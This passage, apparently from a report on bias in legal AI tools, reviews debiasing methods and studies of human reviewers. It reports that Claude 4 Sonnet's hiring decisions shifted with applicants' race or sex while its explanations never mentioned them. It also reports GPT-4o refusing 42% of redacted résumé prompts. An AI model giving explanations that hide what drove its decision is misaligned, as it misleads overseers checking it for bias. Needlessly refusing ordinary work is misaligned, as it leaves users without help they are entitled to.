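Mitigation is any change meant to reduce bias. A provider can change the model's training data, the training method, how the model's scores are processed, what text it is given, or the workflow around it. Researchers have tried most of these remedies, but few on legal text, and a remedy that succeeds on one measure often fails on another.

### Changing the training data

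Leaving out old opinions hardly changed the associations that Matthews and colleagues measured, so discarding text is a weak remedy. Other methods keep the text but change how much weight each part gets.

Reweighting gives more weight to examples from a small group. Suppose 60% of a court's decisions are in German, 35% in French and 5% in Italian. If each Italian decision has a weight of nearly 7 and each German one a little over 0.5, the three languages have equal influence on the model. Balanced sampling, which draws equal numbers from each group at every step of training, has much the same effect, so the model trains on the same few Italian decisions repeatedly.

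*FairLex* (Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues, 2022) tested balanced sampling on court decisions. Models were scored with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 here and is high only if a model finds most of the cases in a category and is usually right when it assigns one. In one task, the model read the facts of European human rights cases and predicted which rights the court would find violated. Balancing the groups of accused states raised the average score from 53.2 to 54.4 and the lower group score from 44.9 to 48.9. In another task, the model predicted whether Switzerland's highest court would approve a request. Balancing the languages reduced the average score from 67.8 to 66.4 and the lowest language score from 65.0 to 61.7. The model may have memorised the Italian decisions, because there were only about 3,000 of them and balancing repeated them often.

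A developer can also swap identities by adding a copy of every training sentence in which "he" becomes "she" and the reverse, so that neither sex appears more often beside "engineer" or "denied". Sevim and colleagues cite a related experiment, in which further training on gender-neutral text reduced a language model's bias in a test about professions. Swapping needs care with legal text because it can produce nonsense, such as a pregnancy discrimination case with a male plaintiff, and because a swapped copy of any real case describes events that never happened. The provider must therefore keep the copies out of the collection that lawyers search.

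### Removing gender from embeddings

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, worked on the embeddings themselves. They took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "woman" and "man", and subtracted one word's numbers from the other's in each pair. The ten differences pointed in roughly the same direction, which they called the gender direction, g. They then removed that direction from every word w that should be neutral, leaving words such as "mother" alone:

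w′ = (w − (w · g)g) / |w − (w · g)g|

Suppose the gender direction g is (1, 0) and "nurse" is at (0.6, 0.8). The gender part of "nurse" is 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0.6, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 0.8), and scaling that back to length 1 gives (0, 1). "Nurse" is now at right angles to the gender direction, so it leans towards neither sex.

Crowd workers judged 19% of the embedding's analogies for "she" and "he" to be stereotyped before this change, and 6% afterwards. The embedding's score on a standard analogy test stayed at 57.0. A further step moved paired words, such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", until both were equally close to every neutral word. Lawyers would notice a drawback, because to "grandfather" a regulation is to exempt existing cases from it, and Bolukbasi and colleagues warn that equalising the pair removes this distinction.

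Sevim and colleagues applied the method to embeddings trained on legal text. In one existing legal embedding, all but one of the listed crime-related words were more closely associated with men. The method reduced this gender association to about a hundred-millionth of a unit. By these measures, it removed the bias with little or no loss of accuracy in software that used the embeddings to predict human rights rulings.

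Gonen and Goldberg (2019) had already shown in *Lipstick on a Pig* why such a result can mislead. They used software to sort the 1,000 words with the strongest gender lean in the original news embedding into two clusters, based only on how close the words were to each other. The clusters matched the words' original gender lean with 99.9% accuracy before the correction and 92.5% after it. A classifier trained on some of the words predicted the original lean of the others with 98.3% accuracy before the correction and 88.9% after it. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Software that learns to score receptionists lower could therefore score nurses lower too, even if it uses no gendered words.

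The correction had almost no effect when Sevim and colleagues ran the clustering test on their legal embeddings. It did help a program that rates the emotion in a sentence, which generally treated sentences about men and women more alike when it used the corrected embeddings. But the most favorable result came from the measure that the method was designed to satisfy, so a provider should not accept that measure as proof of success.

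### Penalties and adversaries in training

Ordinary training reduces a model's average error, so a model can do well overall while serving a small group badly. A developer can change the goal. One way is to add a penalty for uneven errors:

loss = average error + λ × variance of the groups' errors

The number λ sets how much performance the developer is willing to give up for evenness. Another method, group DRO, keeps raising the weight of whichever groups have the largest errors. With the Swiss decisions, it made results fairer without lowering the average score, which rose from 67.8 to 70.5. The score of the worst-served language rose from 65.0 to 69.9, and the standard deviation between languages fell from 2.1 to 0.6.

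An adversary is a second model that tries to guess a person's group from the main model's internal numbers. Training rewards the main model for doing its task and for making the adversary fail:

loss = average error − λ × adversary's error

In theory, if the adversary can only guess the group at random, the main model can't be using it. In the Swiss trial, however, the adversary lowered the average score to 62.6 and widened the spread to 5.1. Chalkidis and colleagues tested five fairness methods on ten combinations of task and group, and none was consistently best. Their models were small, so current models might respond differently.

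### Separate cut-offs and re-ranking

A provider that rents its model from another company usually can't retrain it but can still adjust its output. Suppose the motion predictor counts any score above 50% as a predicted win, and misses 20% of the 500 winning motions in group a and 40% of the 300 in group b. Lowering the cut-off for group b might let the tool find 240 of that group's winning motions instead of 180, which equalises the miss rates at 20%. But the lower cut-off also labels more losing motions as wins. If these errors rise from 50 to 120, precision for group b drops from 78% to 67%, so its clients will be told "likely to succeed" more often, but less reliably.

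This adjustment takes little work and is easy to reverse. But a research service needs to know each client's group to make it, and often doesn't. The law may also forbid treating clients differently by race or sex.

For search results, the equivalent is to move some documents higher in the list. Suppose a search returns two famous opinions that a lawyer would rate 3 for usefulness, followed by two obscure ones that she would rate 2. Multiplying each rating by the exposure at its rank and adding the results gives the list a value of 6.75. If the service moves the obscure opinions to second and third place, their share of exposure rises from 36% to 44% and the list's value falls to 6.55, a loss of 3%. If the obscure opinions were useless, the same move would reduce the list's value by 12%. Re-ranking is therefore a good remedy when a service ranks relevant cases too low, but only if the service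 can identify which cases are relevant.

### Telling the model to ignore a characteristic

The easiest remedy is to add a warning against bias to the prompt. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four warnings on models that screened job applicants. With a plain prompt, the warnings seemed to work. Interview rates for Black and white applicants differed by less than two percentage points in all four open models.

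The researchers then made the prompt more realistic by adding an employer's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The warnings stayed the same, but the gap in one model, Mistral Small, grew from 2 points to 11. Wherever a gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Deleting the references to diversity from the employer's description left gaps of similar size, so those references were not the reason.

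Asking three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of applicants. In one test, the applicant's apparent race or sex changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés, and none of its written explanations mentioned either. A lawyer who checks an assistant's reasons for signs of bias could likewise miss it.

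*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in another language. Five models scored 60 résumés in Japanese format, each under 12 male and 12 female names. Female names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. When the researchers told the models to disregard the applicant's name and gender completely, the gap fell only to 0.14 points, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. They tried only one wording of this instruction, so a better one may exist.

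An instruction can also change answers in ways that a comparison between groups doesn't reveal. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models told to ignore race and gender with the same models given prompts that left those details out. The instruction partly reduced the differences between groups, but it made the answers as a whole less like those given without the details, and the models answered "yes" more often. A law firm that added such an instruction to its intake tool might treat groups more equally but accept too many weak cases from all of them.

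### Hiding names, and what still shows

Removing the information should be more reliable than asking a model to ignore it. When Hoffstedde and colleagues had a filter replace each name with a placeholder, the advantage for women almost vanished. This was bound to happen, because the two versions of each résumé differed only in the name. The result shows that the name caused the gap, but not that hiding names would be enough for real applicants, whose résumés differ in other ways too. The placeholder also unexpectedly led GPT-4o to refuse to answer 42% of the redacted prompts, apparently because of its own safety filter.

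Hiding names would also leave any effect of descriptive wording in place. In the salary estimates that Keita and colleagues collected, the name, title and pronouns explained only about a third to three fifths of the gap between men and women in the cases where they had a detectable effect.

The trial closest to legal work comes from California, where prosecutors must make their first charging decision from a police report with names, mentions of race and descriptions of skin colour removed. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested bc2, a program they had built to do this redaction with a language model. Prosecutors used it in at least 119,030 cases in 2025. In a test on 1,067 reports, bc2 left at least one forbidden detail in 3.3%. An earlier version had missed police abbreviations such as "W/F" for a white woman.

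How well redaction software works depends on the document. OpenAI's Privacy Filter caught every name in the Japanese study but missed at least one name in 66.6% of these police reports. The résumé prompts gave the name in a labelled field, but a police report, much like a lawyer's case file, can run to many pages and mention a dozen people.

Walia and colleagues then asked how well race could still be guessed after a perfect redaction. A language model rated how strongly each kind of detail in 1,445 reports suggested the arrested person's race, and a statistical model combined the ratings. The researchers measured how often the statistical model ranked a report about a non-white person above one about a white person from the same county. Random guessing would score 0.5.

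| Information available | Score |
|---|---|
| Full report | 0.821 |
| Without the details California's rules cover | 0.702 |
| Also without locations, hairstyle, and hair and eye colour | 0.627 |
| County, alleged offence and other basic facts only | 0.529 |

California's rule therefore left a good deal of the signal in place, and hiding addresses and neighbourhoods removed much of what remained. An experienced prosecutor might guess better or worse than the model that produced the ratings. Prosecutors might also assume that every hidden name belongs to the group they see most often, and so treat everyone more harshly.

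The researchers chose to leave some clues in, arguing that if a victim speaks in African American Vernacular English, the prosecutor should probably read the victim's actual words. This difficulty is greater in legal research, where an asylum claim makes no sense without the client's nationality and a discrimination claim may depend on her race. Redaction suits a narrow task, such as valuing a wrist injury, where a lawyer can say in advance which facts shouldn't matter.

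### Editing the model's internal activity

Karvonen and Marks went further and tried to remove race and gender inside the model. Each layer of a language model represents each fragment of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers ran the model on artificial prompts that differed only in a person's race and averaged the activations for each group. They rescaled the difference between the averages to get a race direction u in each layer, and found a gender direction in the same way.

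They then found the midpoint b between the two groups along that direction, and moved every new list of activations v to it:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Suppose u is (1, 0) and the two groups average 6 and 2 along it, so b is 4. Activations of (5, 2) become (4, 2). The race component is now the same for everyone, and the other number hasn't changed. Setting the component to zero would have been simpler, but in early tests it made some models stop giving usable answers.

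In the realistic hiring prompts, the edit reduced the gaps to under one point in most cases and under 2.5 in all. It also worked when the résumé contained no name but mentioned a historically Black college, from which the models had apparently inferred race. The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma 2, and 1.1 and 3.7 for two versions of Gemma 3. The method needs access to a model's internals, so a legal provider that rents a closed model can't apply it without the developer's help.

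In *Breaking Down Bias*, Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025) tried pruning, which permanently switches off parts of a model. They asked Llama 3 8B what to offer a seller and varied the seller's name. They scored each neuron, a small unit inside the model, by how much it contributed to the answer. They then switched off the neurons that ranked high for Black names but not for white names.

The unpruned model's suggested prices were 0.59 standard deviations lower for Black sellers. The share of this gap that pruning removed depended on where the researchers had looked for neurons to prune.

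| Where they found the neurons to remove | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| No pruning | −0.59 |
| The same product | +0.07 |
| Other products | −0.20 |
| Other kinds of request, such as services and finance | −0.37 |

After pruning, at least 98% of the answers stayed within the original model's price range, so the pruning did little damage to performance on this task. But its effect did not transfer well to other contexts. Ma and colleagues conclude that racial bias is partly a general concept in the model and partly specific to each context, and that companies that adapt models to particular uses should therefore be legally responsible for reducing it.

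The two studies' results seem to conflict on whether a remedy found in one setting works in another, perhaps because the studies used different methods and models. Karvonen and Marks also took their race direction from prompts about many kinds of decision but tested it only on hiring. Their success is weak evidence that the remedy would work for settlement advice, and the pruning results give some reason to expect it to be less effective there. A legal provider would have to repeat the test in each area of law.

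Work from 2026 supports looking inside models but also shows that demographic information is hard to remove. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) took the difference between a model's activations for white and Black names and used it to turn approvals into denials. The difference between two names of the same race had far less effect. The model therefore held information about race that could change its decisions. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tried to switch the gender encoded in Llama 2's activations. A classifier could read the original gender 78.1% of the time before the change and 63.3% after it. With the older methods in the comparison, the classifier could read it 89% to 99% of the time, more often than with no change at all. This resembles the fault that Gonen and Goldberg found in embeddings. The newer method lowered accuracy in identifying professions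 by 6.7 points.

### When equality makes people worse off

A provider can close a gap by harming the better-served group, which is called levelling down. The motion predictor missed 20% of group a's winning motions and 40% of group b's. Instead of lowering the cut-off for group b, the provider could raise the one for group a until the tool misses 40% of that group's winning motions too. The tool would then miss another 100 winning motions in group a, with no benefit to group b.

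A training method that rewards equality can produce this outcome even though nobody would openly choose it. In each of the following trials by Chalkidis and colleagues, the spread between groups shrank. The arrows run from the F1 score under ordinary training to the F1 score under the fairness method.

| Task, groups and method | Average score | Spread | Worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss rulings by language, group DRO | 67.8 → 70.5 | 2.1 → 0.6 | 65.0 → 69.9 |
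| European rulings by applicant's age, variance penalty | 54.1 → 55.0 | 5.9 → 4.5 | 46.2 → 49.8 |
| Swiss rulings by area of law, group DRO | 69.4 → 57.5 | 9.6 → 5.6 | 56.9 → 52.6 |
| US Supreme Court topics by liberal or conservative outcome, adversary | 78.1 → 41.0 | 1.6 → 0.8 | 76.6 → 40.3 |

Every measure improved in the top two rows. In the bottom two, the groups became more equal because the model got worse for everyone, even the group it had served worst. The Supreme Court model lost nearly half its score to close a gap that was small to begin with. Area of law and political direction aren't protected attributes, but the same thing could happen with sex or race. An auditor who saw only the spread would have approved all four models. The worst-served group's score shows this problem, so providers should report it alongside any gap.

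These results also suggest that, contrary to a common assumption, improving fairness need not reduce accuracy. If a model performs poorly on Italian decisions, improving its performance on them can raise its average. Fairness and accuracy do conflict when the method removes information that the task needs. For example, the words that mark a Supreme Court opinion as liberal may well also reveal its subject.

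### Gains for one group that cost another

Most remedies target one characteristic, but they may also change bias concerning others. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) trained language models to reduce gender bias and then tested them on characteristics that the training hadn't targeted. Overall results improved, but on ambiguous questions, where the text doesn't settle the answer, bias concerning physical appearance became significantly worse in every model, and results for sexual orientation and disability also worsened. Lawyers often work with incomplete facts, so results on the ambiguous questions are probably a better guide to legal use than the overall results.

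Prompts meant to reduce bias can also increase it for some traits. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that asking Llama 3 8B to reconsider its answers reduced the carry-over of its built-in bias for nationality and physical appearance, made no difference for age or religion, and increased it for sexual orientation.

*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) found that reducing one bias sometimes improved others and sometimes worsened them. It also describes three runs in which a score of basic language ability changed greatly, rising in two and falling by more than 20% in the third. A provider that corrects its assistant's treatment of women should therefore repeat its tests for bias by race, age and disability, as well as its ordinary accuracy tests, before releasing the change.

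### Correcting the tool without rewriting the law

An employer that removes applicants' sex from a hiring model loses little information that it was entitled to use. Removing bias from legal research tools is harder, because lawyers rely on them to learn what courts have said, including what they said out of prejudice.

Suppose that in 1955 a state's highest court gave a mother custody because young children "naturally belong with women", and no later court has overruled the decision. A father's lawyer asks an AI research assistant what the court held. If the provider has tuned the assistant to avoid stereotypes, the summary may say that the court weighed the children's interests and preferred the mother. This sounds fairer than the opinion, but it is false. The lawyer's best argument against the ruling is that it rests on a generalisation about women, and the summary leaves out the evidence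 for that. If she repeats the summary in a brief, she will misstate the law to the judge.

A prediction tool that learns from many rulings against fathers will forecast that fathers lose, and the forecast may be right. A father needs to know that before he spends money on a lawsuit. But if fathers hear the forecast and give up, fewer judges get the chance to rule differently, and the next version of the tool learns from a record in which fathers still seldom win. The strength of this feedback loop in practice is unknown. It requires only that clients act on the forecasts, and firms presumably pay for forecasts so that clients can use them.

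A softened summary can do harm even though lawyers can read the full opinion, because they use summaries to decide which opinions to open. An assistant that repeats a stereotype may also help spread it. Quoting the words and attributing them to the 1955 court largely addresses this concern, because it shows readers what the court thought without presenting it as advice.

Sevim and colleagues made a related distinction when they left US Supreme Court cases out of their collection. They reasoned that cases partly describe real events and may reflect real differences in crime, whereas legislation should be neutral between the sexes. The distinction is useful but a little too simple, because an opinion contains the judge's reasoning as well as the facts of the case, and a stereotype in that reasoning does not reflect real differences in crime.

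One remedy is to leave the opinion as it is and add a note that the ruling rests on a presumption about mothers. The record stays accurate, and the lawyer is free to disagree with the note. But services can fail to add warnings, as they did with slavery cases, and readers may take the absence of a warning as a sign that a case is sound. The search step must also pass the note to the language model along with the opinion, or the summary will omit the warning.

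Another remedy is to show contrary authority, such as a later case in which the court refused to presume anything about mothers. Unlike a warning, this gives the father's lawyer something to cite. But a later case from a lower court or another state can mislead her, so the service should show whether each ruling binds the judge. The service also cannot show rulings missing from its collection, like the reversals McAlister found. Adding cases may also change the assistant's estimate of the claim, since the recorded outcomes of past cases affected several of the models Yao and colleagues tested.

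The most promising approach is to treat retrieval and prediction differently. The service should report what a court said without changing it, but it can correct how it finds and ranks opinions, for example by ignoring the parents' sex when it compares the facts of custody cases. A lawyer working on a sex discrimination claim would need to switch that correction off, because the parties' sex is central to the claim.

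For predictions, the service could show two figures. Suppose that, based on past rulings, it estimates the father's chance at 35%, and estimates 50% for the same file with the parents' sexes swapped. The lawyer can use the 35% to answer the client's question about his chances. The difference is a reason to look for contrary authority and to ask why the courts ruled as they did. The 50% is only a rough guide, since it depends on what else the provider assumes would change along with the parents' sex.

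Annotation and contrary authority both fit into this approach, but the approach would need its own trial with lawyers using a real product. It is difficult to apply in practice because a research assistant may quote a ruling, predict an outcome and recommend a settlement in a single paragraph. The provider would have to make the assistant separate and label these parts so that the lawyer can distinguish the court's words, the forecast and the advice.

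## Studies of professionals who review model output

No mitigation removes every bias, so providers and regulators also rely on people to check the software's output. In one survey, 80% of organisations that use AI hiring tools said they reject no applicants without human review (University of Washington, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds*, 2025). Legal providers can also point to human review, since lawyers have a duty to supervise the work they sign.

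The argument that professional review reduces bias depends on four premises: the reviewer sees the biased output, can recognise the bias, has the time and a reason to act on it, and makes changes that reduce it. If any of these is false, review may leave the bias in place or even add to it.

### What one reviewer cannot see

Some bias exists only across many cases. Suppose an intake tool recommends accepting 60% of men's claims and 50% of women's, although the claims are equally strong. A lawyer reviews 20 of each in a year. Any single recommendation looks reasonable, and in nearly a third of such years, by chance, the women in her files would do at least as well as the men. The formula for sizing a controlled test gives the number of files of each sex she would need to detect the gap reliably:

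n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 384

At 20 a year, that would take her about 19 years.

Researchers who can pool hiring records can detect disparities sooner than a recruiter who sees only her own shortlist. In *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports on a study of tools that screen millions of applicants. The study found that more than a quarter of applications from Black job seekers went to positions where the algorithm's results were unequal enough to trigger federal discrimination scrutiny.

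Even a government department may have too few cases to test a tool for bias. *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026), a review for the Nuffield Foundation, describes tools that summarise asylum interviews and country guidance for British officials, who still make the decisions. About 9% of the outputs were inaccurate. The Home Office could not test whether the errors fell more heavily on some groups because its pilot covered too few people.

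A reviewer also can't see a document that the search never retrieved. If *Jones v. Gelb* is missing from the collection, the Boston lawyer can confirm that every citation in the assistant's answer is correct and still give her client the wrong advice.

Reviewers can spot gaps more easily when the law lists what a file must contain than in legal research, where there is no list of the cases that should appear. In California, if a consumer doesn't respond to a lawsuit from a company that bought their debt, the company can win by default only if it proves certain facts, such as the date of the last payment. A reviewer who finds no proof of that date knows something is missing.

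### Recognising a biased recommendation

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people resist racially biased advice. They asked 528 Americans, recruited online, to choose three of five job candidates in four minutes. Two candidates were white and two were from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). These four had similar qualifications, and the fifth was unqualified. Each participant made four choices. They made the first without advice and the other three with recommendations that the researchers had written to imitate an AI system. The table covers high-status jobs, such as construction manager.

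| Candidates the "AI" recommended | Chance that a participant chose more white than non-white candidates |
|---|---|
| No recommendations | 49% |
| One white, one non-white | 49% |
| White candidates about 74% of the time | 75% |
| Only white candidates | 90% |
| White candidates about 26% of the time | 25% |
| Only non-white candidates | 9% |

Participants treated white and non-white candidates equally when they had no AI advice, but when the advice was moderately biased, they reproduced its bias almost exactly. Even participants who called the recommendations poor often followed them. When the AI favoured only non-white candidates for high-status jobs, these participants were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates than when they had no advice.

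The experiment probably overstates how far people will defer to a recommendation when they have grounds to disagree. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so the recommendation worked as a tie-breaker, and following it never meant hiring someone worse. The bias was also hard to recognise, because a fair system picking two of the four at random would choose both white candidates one time in six.

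The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a study in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept an output because an automated system produced it. The study concerned ordinary errors, not social bias, but if experts miss an AI system's errors in a task that they are trained to do and that has a right answer, they may well overlook a slanted adjective in a summary.

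### Time and a reason to disagree

Staff at the Los Angeles trial court, the largest in the United States, review up to 30,000 requests for default judgment in debt cases each year. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, estimate that a court attorney has about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements. The files average 55 pages. Law students the researchers trained to do the same checks took 14 minutes per case. When these students audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment without AI, they found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment and 10% should have ended in a smaller award. If a court gave its attorneys an AI summary but still allowed only four minutes per case, it could hardly expect them to check the summary carefully.

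*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) reports an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. One third had no AI, one third had a "fair" AI that ignored sex and nationality, and one third had a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and mildly favoured Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

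The warning made no detectable difference. Participants followed the discriminatory AI as much as the fair one. Without AI, they had favoured women, but with the generic AI they favoured men.

Participants in Gaudeul and colleagues' study deferred to the AI much less than those in Wilson and colleagues' experiment. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. But recommendations can shift the overall outcome even when people often ignore them.

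The incentives probably influenced participants' choices. The experimenters paid participants according to how well the chosen applicant performed, and most would have earned more by following either AI. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. A lawyer whose firm rewards quick intake decisions has a similar reason to accept the tool's advice.

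The EDPS notes that reviewers may also fear overruling a system that turns out to be right. In 2017, police in Durham, England, introduced a tool that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision but frequently followed the tool. This doesn't prove that they deferred to it, since they may have reached the same conclusions independently.

Judges' use of risk scores raises the same difficulty. The Wisconsin judge who cited a defendant's high COMPAS score clearly took it into account, but nobody knows what sentence he would have given without it. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, written by researchers in this field, lists felony sentencing among the areas where studies found that human oversight failed to prevent discriminatory decisions, but it also reports that child welfare experts have corrected wrong advice from an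 algorithm.

### Corrections in the wrong direction

A reviewer can also add bias. Suppose 100 of 1,000 case summaries are slanted against the client. A lawyer corrects 60 of them, which leaves 40, but her edits also introduce a slant into 5% of the 900 sound summaries, which adds 45. There are now 85 slanted summaries, only 15% fewer than before her review.

In Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment, participants' own preferences affected their choices as strongly with an AI as without one. The fair AI removed the gap between the sexes but not the preference for German applicants. In a field experiment reported in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) also found that human recruiters' assessments showed several cognitive biases that the AI's did not.

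The best evidence in favour of human review comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies for which Jobindex recruiters contacted candidates. The recruiters could start from a list of AI recommendations or skip it and search the CV database themselves. Kaya and Bogers divided the share of available women who were selected by the share of available men who were selected, so a ratio of 1 means parity.

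| How candidates were chosen | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| AI's top recommendations, with no human review | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who used the list and then searched | 0.85 |
| – candidates they took from the list | 0.79 |
| – candidates they found by searching afterwards | 0.88 |

Human involvement clearly moved the results towards parity. It is less clear that people with AI did better than people alone, because recruiters chose when to use the list. The AI's top recommendations had a ratio of 0.71 for the vacancies where recruiters used the list, which implies about 0.68 for the other vacancies. The two sets of vacancies therefore already differed, which could account for much of the gap between 0.81 and 0.85.

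The recruiters also could not see candidates' names, photos or sex, so they could not have been deliberately correcting a mostly male list unless they guessed candidates' sex from the career histories. Perhaps they judged candidates on different grounds from the software.

### Trials with law students

Randomised trials in law have mostly measured whether AI improves the speed and quality of people's work, not whether people notice its bias. In the first, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave some law students GPT-4 for realistic legal tasks, and graders marked the work without knowing who had used it. The students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently.

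A later trial with 127 law students found larger gains. Each student did two tasks without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, a legal tool that retrieves sources (Michigan Law Quadrangle, 2025). LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) reports that both tools improved the work on four of the six assignments. According to AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026), students submitted about as many invented facts or sources with Vincent AI as without AI, but o1-preview introduced new ones. The students therefore did not catch all of o1-preview's errors, even though graders would mark their work for accuracy.

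Some judges fear that relying on AI will erode the skills that review requires. The evidence so far is mixed. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* discusses a trial in which law students who used AI early in an exercise did better later, after the researchers took it away. It also warns of risks when students use AI to revise their analysis.

Worledge and colleagues came closest to testing how people review model output. They built an assistant that checks each legal requirement in a debt case and cites the passage or table that supports its recommendation. In a randomised trial with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. The gains were largest, with up to 62% fewer errors, where the reviewer would otherwise have had to search many documents.

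The researchers also changed defendants' names to suggest different races and sexes, and found no meaningful difference in the assistant's accuracy. That test involved only the software, so it can't show whether reviewers would have caught a bias if there had been one.

### How the public rates a human decision made with AI

A human decision-maker is also supposed to reassure the people affected. Sargeant describes a study by Tomlinson and others that tested this with 1,186 people in the UK. Some read about an ordinary appeal to a benefits tribunal. Others read about the same kind of appeal, except that AI had summarised the bundle, the file of documents the judge reads beforehand. A human judge decided the case in both versions.

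| Response | Ordinary appeal | AI-summarised bundle |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that the process ensured fairness | 57.9% | 21.7% |
| Strongly agreed that the judge could make an informed decision | 33.3% | 7.5% |

Participants often saw the summary as a shortcut that did not fit the judge's role. In a second experiment, with 1,242 people, AI summarised the hearing instead. The share who agreed that the process was fair fell from 23.3% to 14.5%, a smaller drop than in the first experiment, from a much lower starting point.

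These people were reacting to a short description, not to a hearing of their own, and their ratings don't measure whether the summaries were biased. Attitudes also vary. A survey experiment with 2,246 Kenyans found no significant difference in perceived legitimacy between decisions informed by a human law clerk and those informed by an AI one. In a British study of note-taking in social care, people trusted AI notes about as much as handwritten ones if a person reviewed the AI notes. The tribunal result still suggests that telling claimants "a judge makes the decision" may not satisfy them.

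### What public defenders want

Public defenders represent people who can't afford a lawyer, often with very little time for each. Some in Utah have had as many as 525 misdemeanour cases. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* reports interviews with 17 people who work or have worked in public defence. The sample is small, and most participants had not used AI professionally.

Sixteen of the 17 were eager for help with evidence. They wanted software to transcribe body-camera footage, find the moment when an officer reads a suspect his rights, or pick out duplicates among a hundred thousand records. They saw a narrower role for AI in legal research, and most doubted that it could do much in court or in planning a defence. One said, "Clients have a right to counsel, not to machines." They also wanted tools that keep client information inside the office.

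All the interviewees insisted that a person must verify the output. Some already search an AI transcript for a keyword and then play the recording at that point to hear what the speaker said. But these lawyers have exceptionally little time, and one interviewee expected that lawyers short of time would be tempted to accept the output without checking it.

### Forms of review that help

The defenders' method works because they can open the original with one click, and experiments support this approach. Worledge and colleagues cite a trial with 206 law students in which AI highlighting of passages in a legal complaint cut the time needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. They also cite studies where explanations of a model's reasoning made people more likely to accept wrong advice, while evidence they could check made them less likely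 to accept it. An AI research assistant should therefore open the cited opinion at the relevant paragraph instead of explaining why the case is reliable.

Citations help reviewers check what an answer includes, but to find what it omits, they need to search separately, preferably in another database. The candidates whom Jobindex recruiters found through their own searches were closer to parity than those they took from the AI's list. This is encouraging, but nobody has tested whether searching separately has a similar effect in legal research.

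The evidence for training is weaker. Wilson and colleagues had some participants take an Implicit Association Test, the sorting exercise on which the embedding test is modelled, before choosing candidates. This seemed to make them about 13% more likely to choose people who did not fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine found that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

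The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on how their decisions turned out. Both seem sensible, but the study did not test them. The experts who took part recommended monitoring the combined decisions of people and software, which is also the only way to find a gap like the one in the intake example. A firm could also test its reviewers directly by mixing slanted summaries of invented cases into a training exercise. It should include sound summaries as well, and count how many of the sound ones the lawyers make worse.

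## How providers put fairness into practice and what they disclose

Unlike a single lawyer, a provider has the outputs for all its customers, so it can test for gaps between groups before it releases a product and monitor for them afterwards. But someone first has to define "fair" precisely enough to test whether the product meets the definition.

### A release test for one feature

A litigation analytics tool might read court orders, record whether the judge granted each motion, and report, for example, that a judge grants 40% of motions to dismiss. The tool only extracts outcomes, so a lawyer can check each one by reading the order. Tests of predictions are much harder to interpret. Sargeant describes a study of 59,112 Canadian refugee decisions in which different statistical methods gave conflicting signs of bias and could not separate legally justified differences from unjustified ones.

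The provider should choose a fairness metric based on the harm the tool could cause. Matthews and colleagues worried that such a tool might miss successful motions by people with certain surnames and so discourage lawyers from filing new ones. The miss rate for granted motions fits this harm.

The harm also helps to set the threshold. Suppose judges grant 40% of motions and the tool records 5% of the granted ones as denied. The reported grant rate is then 38%, two points too low. If the provider decides that this error may be at most one point larger for one group than for another, the largest acceptable gap in miss rates is:

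0.01 / 0.40 = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points

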